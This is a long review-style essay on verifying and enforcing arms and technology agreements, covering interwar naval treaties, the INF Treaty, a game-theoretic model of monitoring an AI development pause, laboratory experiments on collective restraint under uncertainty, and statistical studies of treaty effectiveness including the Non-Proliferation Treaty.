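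Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have solved this. The Allies had inspected Germany after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the system had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

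This is probably the best of the three tests, because the documents record the reasons the model predicts. Coe and Vaynman also checked the records for a rival explanation, that governments limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones, and found little sign of it. The model does not explain why the naval treaties ended. Germany and Japan abandoned them in the 1930s after political changes at home, and better monitoring would not have prevented that.

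The Cold War evidence consists of two pairs of negotiations. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Americans asked for extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and some American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. In 1972 they signed SALT I, a similar agreement without inspections. By then satellites could count launchers but not missiles, so the agreement limited launchers. The comparison is imperfect because a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers.

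The other pair led to the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone were not enough to monitor them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. Officials in Washington then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American plants, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

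Inspections at one Soviet factory show how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The factory made both the forbidden SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray-type sensor for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving but learned little else about it.

The Soviet position also changed for political reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorder in the army, and overruled them. This can fit the model as a milder trade-off, but the main evidence for the change is what the leaders said as they moved towards an agreement. Since nobody measured the trade-off separately, it is hard to tell how much a milder trade-off contributed to the agreement and how much new leaders who wanted an agreement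 came to judge the risk differently.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed in period, weapons and states rather than drawing a sample from all failed negotiations.

They suggest other ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and they might not, given that the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. Better satellites and sensors could replace some inspections. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technologies such as small satellites and AI also improve espionage, so they do not always make arms control easier.

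### When civilian and military uses look alike

Britain's difficulty with aircraft recurs with most modern technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) separates two properties that the term "dual-use" usually lumps together. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

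They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: limits agreed, with various kinds of checks | 16 cases, including warships and tanks: many limits agreed, with no inspections or restricted ones |
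| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: some limits agreed, often narrow or with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no limits agreed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", because a deal would need intrusive inspections, which the technology makes dangerous. Anti-satellite weapons are an example of a technology that moved into this zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites.

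Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans found no way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the inspections that could help would disclose too much.

Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it has few uses and is usually separate from other military activity. When West Germany considered nuclear inspections in 1967, it worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors. It did not mention any danger to its conventional forces, and it saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. Ambiguity alone therefore does not have to prevent an agreement.

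The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five cases, and the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. One of the five, biotechnology, did lead to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has major verification problems. Prospects in the two middle categories are predicted to be only "modest", which can fit either success or failure.

The earlier paper credits better satellites for the 1972 missile agreement, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. Missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still stood on large open launch pads, and American analysts could tell the two apart in a 1971 intelligence estimate. Both changes would have made cheating easier to detect, and the historical record does not show which mattered more.

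They predict that military AI will fall into the dead zone. Inspectors would have to look deep into its code for signs of its purpose, and a government that exposed the code might also reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, which requires less inspection but allows a response only after harm has occurred.

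This prediction applies mainly to agreements that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. Inspectors would not need to tell the two apart under an agreement that limited all large training runs. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have sacrificed the vehicles' civilian value. The data on 24 technologies cannot show whether a limit on AI chips would work, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They expect that most of what they left out would also be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

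### A clock on an AI pause

An inspection that reveals a violation helps only if the other side can still respond. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes timely detection one of the tests for verifying AI agreements. It also warns against relying too heavily on nuclear precedents, because some of those agreements depended on rivals accepting parity, and they may not accept it in a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly.

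In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed development while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its lag because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

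Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 24 months each country has 16 times as much, which in the model makes research four times as fast. The gap in capability stays the same, but the follower could close it sooner. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The response window, the time the leader has to detect a violation and act, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time.

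Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. The payoffs to each are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Advance in secret, with no response from the rival | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Keep pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts and both end up with 1.0. Cheating brings no gain if the chance of detection within the window is at least 32 per cent, because the expected payoff is then at most 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is what the country would get by complying. In the model, monitoring produces findings at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate of findings.

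Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. The rate can therefore be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month, and the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below it at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

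Several changes would move that date:

| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |

Equal safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6, which makes cheating less attractive and lets both countries spend more on monitoring. When monitoring costs half as much, the limit is 31.8 months because too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for a cheating country to catch up.

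Rivals have less time when they are closer together. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 follows from assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose illustrative values for compute growth, payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and fixed the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the date could move earlier, to month 12.4. The finding that depends least on these choices is that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows, if everything else stays the same.

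The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. The payoffs assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. In the scenario that supplies the catch-up times, these chances are 2.3 and 80 per cent. At those levels, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would set off such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so monitoring would not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

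In the model, a country that cheated at the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement survives because a rational government would not take that risk, but this offers little reassurance to a government that doubts its rival's calculations. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

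A follower that overtakes the leader may still lose the race. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, while Coe and Vaynman count only the security risk of transparency. A long pause looks harder when both are considered. Between the start of the pause and month 18.9, the required rate of findings rises by about 74 per cent. If inspectors can achieve this only by seeing more of each other's data centres, one side may find the inspections too revealing before either finds them too expensive. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's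 Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

In Gan's model, a pause that also froze the supply of chips would stop the follower's catch-up time from falling, because it falls only as compute grows. In practice, it might still fall, since secret research into better methods could also shorten it. Counting chips might reveal less than inspecting the work they do, which would ease the trade-off. The freeze would require a large sacrifice, because the same chips serve paying customers, and both countries would give up those sales as well as the more capable models.

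## Laboratory experiments on collective restraint

Economists have volunteers play games for real money to see whether people behave as game theory predicts calculating players would. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested Barrett's prediction that fear of a catastrophe sustains cooperation only if the parties know where the danger begins.

In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in 40 groups of ten. Each student received €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Students also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual contributions,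 but neither was binding.

Each group played under one of four conditions. Where a value was uncertain, a computerised wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips, with every number in the range equally likely.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
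| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

With a threshold of 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. A student who withholds that share while the others contribute theirs saves €6 and forgoes €0.75 in returns, for a net gain of €5.25, but triggers the catastrophe. The smallest possible loss from the catastrophe is €10, which exceeds that gain, so uncertainty about the damage gives no student a reason to withhold.

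An uncertain threshold restores the incentive to free ride, as in Barrett's model. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth at most €0.20 to its buyer, counting both the return and the slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Yet each student would have kept €30 if everyone had bought all their chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

Whether students kept their promises depended on the same incentives. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one member gave far less than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged.

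Groups facing an uncertain threshold bought nearly 80 chips, although the theory predicted that purely self-interested students would buy none. Over a third of the students bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which cost each of them €0.50 after the return on their own chips. If all ten members of a group had done this, the pool would have reached 100 and the catastrophe would still have been certain.

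### How precise the knowledge must be

Barrett's theory also predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, each chip changes the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, worth €1.50 to its buyer. That exceeds the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs after its return. If they span 20 chips, each chip is worth only €0.75. The dividing line is 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges:

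| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while no group in the 140 to 160 condition avoided it. Cooperation therefore broke down about where the formula predicted. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not an independent replication.

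The formula also implies that the finding depends on how much players stand to lose. If the catastrophe cost each player €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to 105 chips, and cooperation could in theory survive even the widest range. These experiments did not test losses that large, which would be hard to impose on students who do not have the money. If the same holds for AI, uncertainty about where the danger begins might weaken an agreement less when governments believe that the loss would be enormous compared with what they would give up by holding back.

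Scientists may learn more about a danger as it approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this kind of early warning restores cooperation. The researchers put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account and saw what the others had contributed. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

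Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some of these less informed groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The predictions in the table assume that each player cares only about their own expected payoff.

| Condition | Predicted total | Actual average total | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
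|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $11 | $101 | 42% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $99 | $109 | 38% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $125 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning did not help. Groups that received the narrow warning contributed clearly more in the last five rounds than groups that received no warning. Their probability of avoiding catastrophe was also higher, at 61 per cent compared with 42 per cent, but with only ten groups in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). These groups mostly aimed for the middle of the range, which left them with about even odds. Giving $22 each instead of $20 would have removed the risk entirely, but only two of the ten groups reached that total.

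Uncertainty cut contributions by 15 per cent in Australia, compared with about half in Magdeburg. Australian groups with no warning gave about nine times as much as predicted. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that risk aversion explains part of this gap. The rules probably also helped, because the range in Australia started at zero and every dollar therefore reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg had no effect on it.

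### Pledges, grades and trade penalties

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and then review each other's progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review makes people contribute more. They had 195 students play a similar chip game in groups of five. Catastrophe, which cost each player €20, was certain if the group gave 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100.

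In some groups the students graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's pay. Groups that graded after the final contributions gave 19 per cent more than groups without grading, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent. The increase in contributions was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.11). Grading before the contributions or halfway through had no clear effect on how much groups gave.

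Game theory predicts that grades that carry no penalty will have no effect, and this was nearly right. Review mostly changed what students said they would do. It led them to propose higher targets and then pledge more, but many who pledged a lot gave little. Even with grading at the end, the groups' totals ranged from 25 to 95 chips.

Trade penalties change players' payoffs. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), players voted on whether to make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Under one rule, a single vote imposed this condition on the whole group, while under the other, it took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point.

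Players tried to link free trade to the public good more often when one vote was enough, but then coordinated less well. Requiring broad support led to fewer attempts but better results overall, especially when free trade was worth little compared with the public good. In theory, the relative value of trade should not have affected the players' behaviour. The results support Barrett's case for delaying a treaty's entry into force until enough countries have ratified it.

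### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied competition more directly. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race, which 340 participants completed. In each round both players chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The points for each round were as follows, with the player's own listed first:

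| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the condition.

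Each player could expect 59 points if both always chose safe, compared with about 61 points in the 10 per cent condition, 27 in the 60 per cent condition and 7 in the 90 per cent condition if both always chose unsafe. Mutual restraint was therefore clearly better for both players at the two higher levels of risk, but participants chose unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time in the three conditions, and 58 per cent overall.

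Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a maximum risk of 90 per cent would produce more safe choices than one of 60 per cent, but it did not. The prize structure may explain this. One unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always chooses safe, and even in the 90 per cent condition that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later. About 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two conditions, so its higher rate of unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part. A separate test of each participant's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices in the race.

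The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe option. The odds were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which is consistent with a game of trust.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in a simpler analysis that assumed position mattered equally in every situation. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a new test.

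### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the human results with a formal model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 per cent in the three conditions. The human results showed no drop nearly that sharp.

The researchers then had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models.

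GPT-5.4-nano's average came close to the human rate, but it behaved differently from people, and its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its choices. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven recurring patterns, people's play covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe in the 10 per cent condition and almost never did in the 90 per cent condition. In each condition, its usual choice was the one that earns two identical players more.

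Instructing a model to adopt the most risk-seeking personality instead of the most cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Adding rivals had no consistent effect on the two models that also played in groups of three to five.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the cover story but not the rules moved its rate of unsafe choices between zero and about a third. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, so its errors do not show that those models made similar ones. But results that depend this much on the prompt are poor evidence of how a government or company would behave.

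### From students to states

*Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice* criticises Nicholas Stern's 2009 report on climate change, among other works, for assuming that states behave like individuals in these games. Participants also play for small sums, while a government deciding whether to hold back an important weapon or industry would have far more to gain and lose. In the Australian experiment, participants took home about $20 on average, half of it a fee for attending. A setback in the race cost a winner a few pounds.

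Differences between conditions are therefore more likely to carry over to treaties than the success rates are. Eight out of ten student groups avoided catastrophe, but this does not mean that 80 per cent of treaties with a clear danger line would succeed. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, reduced cooperation in both the German and Australian experiments, which used different rules, and it weakens a state's incentive to contribute in the same way. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) describes further experiments in which unknown thresholds led people to contribute too little or to take too much from a shared resource.

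In some threshold experiments, groups did worse when they did not know the probability of each possible threshold than when they did. Others found no significant difference. The case of unknown probabilities matters for AI because nobody can give governments reliable odds on where the danger begins.

In all these games, players learn exactly what the others have done. They cannot cheat in secret and do not have to admit inspectors, so the experiments leave out the transparency–security trade-off. Cooperation with a known threshold may therefore look easier in the laboratory than it would be between military rivals. In other ways, the laboratory makes cooperation harder, because most of the games bring together anonymous strangers for a single session, while governments deal with one another for decades and can negotiate penalties.

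Most of the games also give every player the same resources. But in an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011), described by Hurlstone and colleagues, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. The rich players went on giving much less once they could choose. Groups avoided catastrophe much more often when they could exchange pledges, because the rich players could then signal that they would make up the difference. An AI agreement between a leader and a laggard might depend on a similar exchange of pledges.

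Players in these experiments also did not have to answer to anyone else for their decisions. A president who accepts a burdensome limit has to defend it to voters, and a chief executive has to defend it to shareholders, who may not share their view of the danger. The experiments therefore cannot show whether such pressure would make restraint harder or, if the public feared the technology, easier.

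## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

Unlike the players in an experiment, governments answer to voters, companies and generals. They have signed enough treaties for researchers to compare the results. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of such comparisons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, in an analysis that covered 53 treaties.

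In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. When they combined the studies in each field, they found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. But nearly every country has joined this convention, so there are hardly any non-members to compare members with, and changes over time can have many other causes.

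### Putting tariffs and wars on one scale

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, child labour and armed conflict, so the plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), proposed dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies between countries. If members of a treaty emit 40 units of a pollutant on average, other countries emit 50 and the standard deviation is 20, the difference of 10 units becomes an effect of 0.5. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

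The finished review used Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. By convention, a value above about 2 counts as statistically significant. The Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. Suppose a study of thousands of trade flows finds that a treaty raised trade by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25. Its Z-statistic is 4. A study of a few weapons programmes might find that a treaty cut their number by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20. Its Z-statistic is only 1.5, although the second treaty may have had a much larger effect.

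Part of the exception for trade and finance could therefore come from better data, but other research supports the exception. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade. The estimates varied widely in size and even in direction, but the average effect was positive and significant.

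The review is much less informative about technology, which is not one of its six fields. It grew out of health research, and under the original plan a study qualified only if it measured health or a social condition that affects health, such as armed conflict, employment or water supply. The review covers 53 treaties, an average of fewer than nine per field. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may show no measurable effect because they have not been studied rigorously.

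### How 90 per cent compliance can mean nothing

Any comparison between members and outsiders also has to account for the selection effect. Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty banning a new weapon. Seventy have no interest in the weapon, and 30 intend to build it whatever happens. Most of the 70 join, as do a few of the 30, who want the diplomatic credit and then break the treaty.

| | Joined | Stayed out |
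|---|---|---|
| Did not want the weapon and did not build it | 63 | 7 |
| Wanted the weapon and built it | 7 | 23 |

Of the treaty's 70 members, 63 (90 per cent) comply. The other 10 per cent build the weapon, compared with 77 per cent of outsiders. The treaty prevented no weapons programmes, because the 30 countries that wanted the weapon are the same 30 that built it. A researcher who knew only the compliance rate and the difference between members and outsiders might still conclude that the treaty had prevented dozens.

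Comparing each country before and after it joins does not solve the problem. If a new government cancels its predecessor's weapons programme and signs the treaty a few months later, the treaty will appear to have ended the programme. Governments signing when they are already changing course could also help explain another of the review's findings, that studies found larger effects immediately after signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks that the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows.

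A better method is to compare countries that had the same intentions. In the table, every country that wanted the weapon built it and no other country did, whether or not they had joined the treaty. Comparing countries within each row therefore gives the correct answer, that membership made no difference. But researchers cannot see intentions and have to infer them from other things, such as whether a country has a hostile neighbour.

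Estimates of a treaty's effect can depend on the statistical model. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this apparent effect came from which countries had accepted the rule. *New View on Treaty Effects* summarises a rejoinder from critics who objected that von Stein's method also rested on strong assumptions. They matched similar countries with one another and still found that the commitment had a meaningful effect. A treaty can attract countries that would have complied anyway and still restrain others.

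### Punishment or help

High compliance rates started a long dispute about enforcement. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, governments' inability to do what they had promised, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They saw most violations as problems to solve together, and recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They thought that sanctions were expensive, that only major powers could impose them unilaterally, and that retaliation could set off more retaliation. A fine also does not give a government the staff or money it needs to comply.

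Downs and colleagues answered with an analogy. A school board member counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts and finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals than in one that has not. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and may be choosing ones that are easy to comply with.

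The argument depends on what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and as the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

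They looked for the same pattern in real treaties. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade agreements became more demanding over time, and their enforcement became stronger. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorised sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object.

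The nuclear cuts agreed at the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well, because they reduced warheads by about 40 per cent with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have departed less from what Moscow would have done anyway. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can attribute every deep treaty that held without enforcement to a change of interests.

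Their evidence on deliberate cheating is more straightforward. The interwar naval treaties limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came to nearly 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Coe and Vaynman thought such excesses mattered little militarily, but a lack of capacity to comply doesn't explain why a navy would build an oversized ship.

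Chayes and Chayes think no one can measure the general level of compliance. They treat "states usually comply" and "states break treaties whenever it suits them" as rival starting assumptions that no data can settle. If they are right, a high compliance rate cannot prove either their case for assistance or the case for sanctions.

In the review of 53 treaties, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results among treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier counts a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues and counts against relying on transparency alone, but the review did not cover technical or financial help, the main remedy Chayes and Chayes propose.

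Selection can distort this finding too, because governments decide which treaties have sanctions. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if they accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, and less effective if they insist on sanctions where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation.

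Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. This may be because a country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to withdraw their own concessions, even if that penalty is not written into the treaty.

### The nuclear treaty, with selection taken into account

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-studied case of a treaty that restrains a technology. Its members promise not to spread nuclear weapons, and all but the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but as in the example of 100 countries, some of those that most wanted the weapon stayed out. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without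 ever joining.

Earlier statistical studies disagreed about the treaty. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 found that membership went with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection directly in a study published in 2016. They worked with country-years, each of which is one country in one year, and proceeded in three steps:

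1. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its characteristics.
2. They paired country-years that looked very similar, except that one country was a member and the other was not.
3. They compared how often the members and the non-members in this matched sample pursued nuclear weapons.

The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. If the method fully corrected for other differences between countries that joined and those that did not, membership reduced the yearly chance by about five-sixths.

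The CSIS appraisal doubts that it did. A country may be a member because it never wanted the bomb, because its allies pressed it to join, or because an earlier government favoured the treaty and its successor found leaving too conspicuous. The treaty makes no difference in the first case and may matter a great deal in the other two, but all three countries appear in the data as members. Researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Researchers are also unsure when some secret programmes started and ended, and there have been so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change the result.

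Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse the direction of their finding. The CSIS appraisal accepts this and calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but adds that probably no data could ever fully settle the question. A weaker hidden factor could still account for a good part of the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation than that it reduced it by five-sixths.

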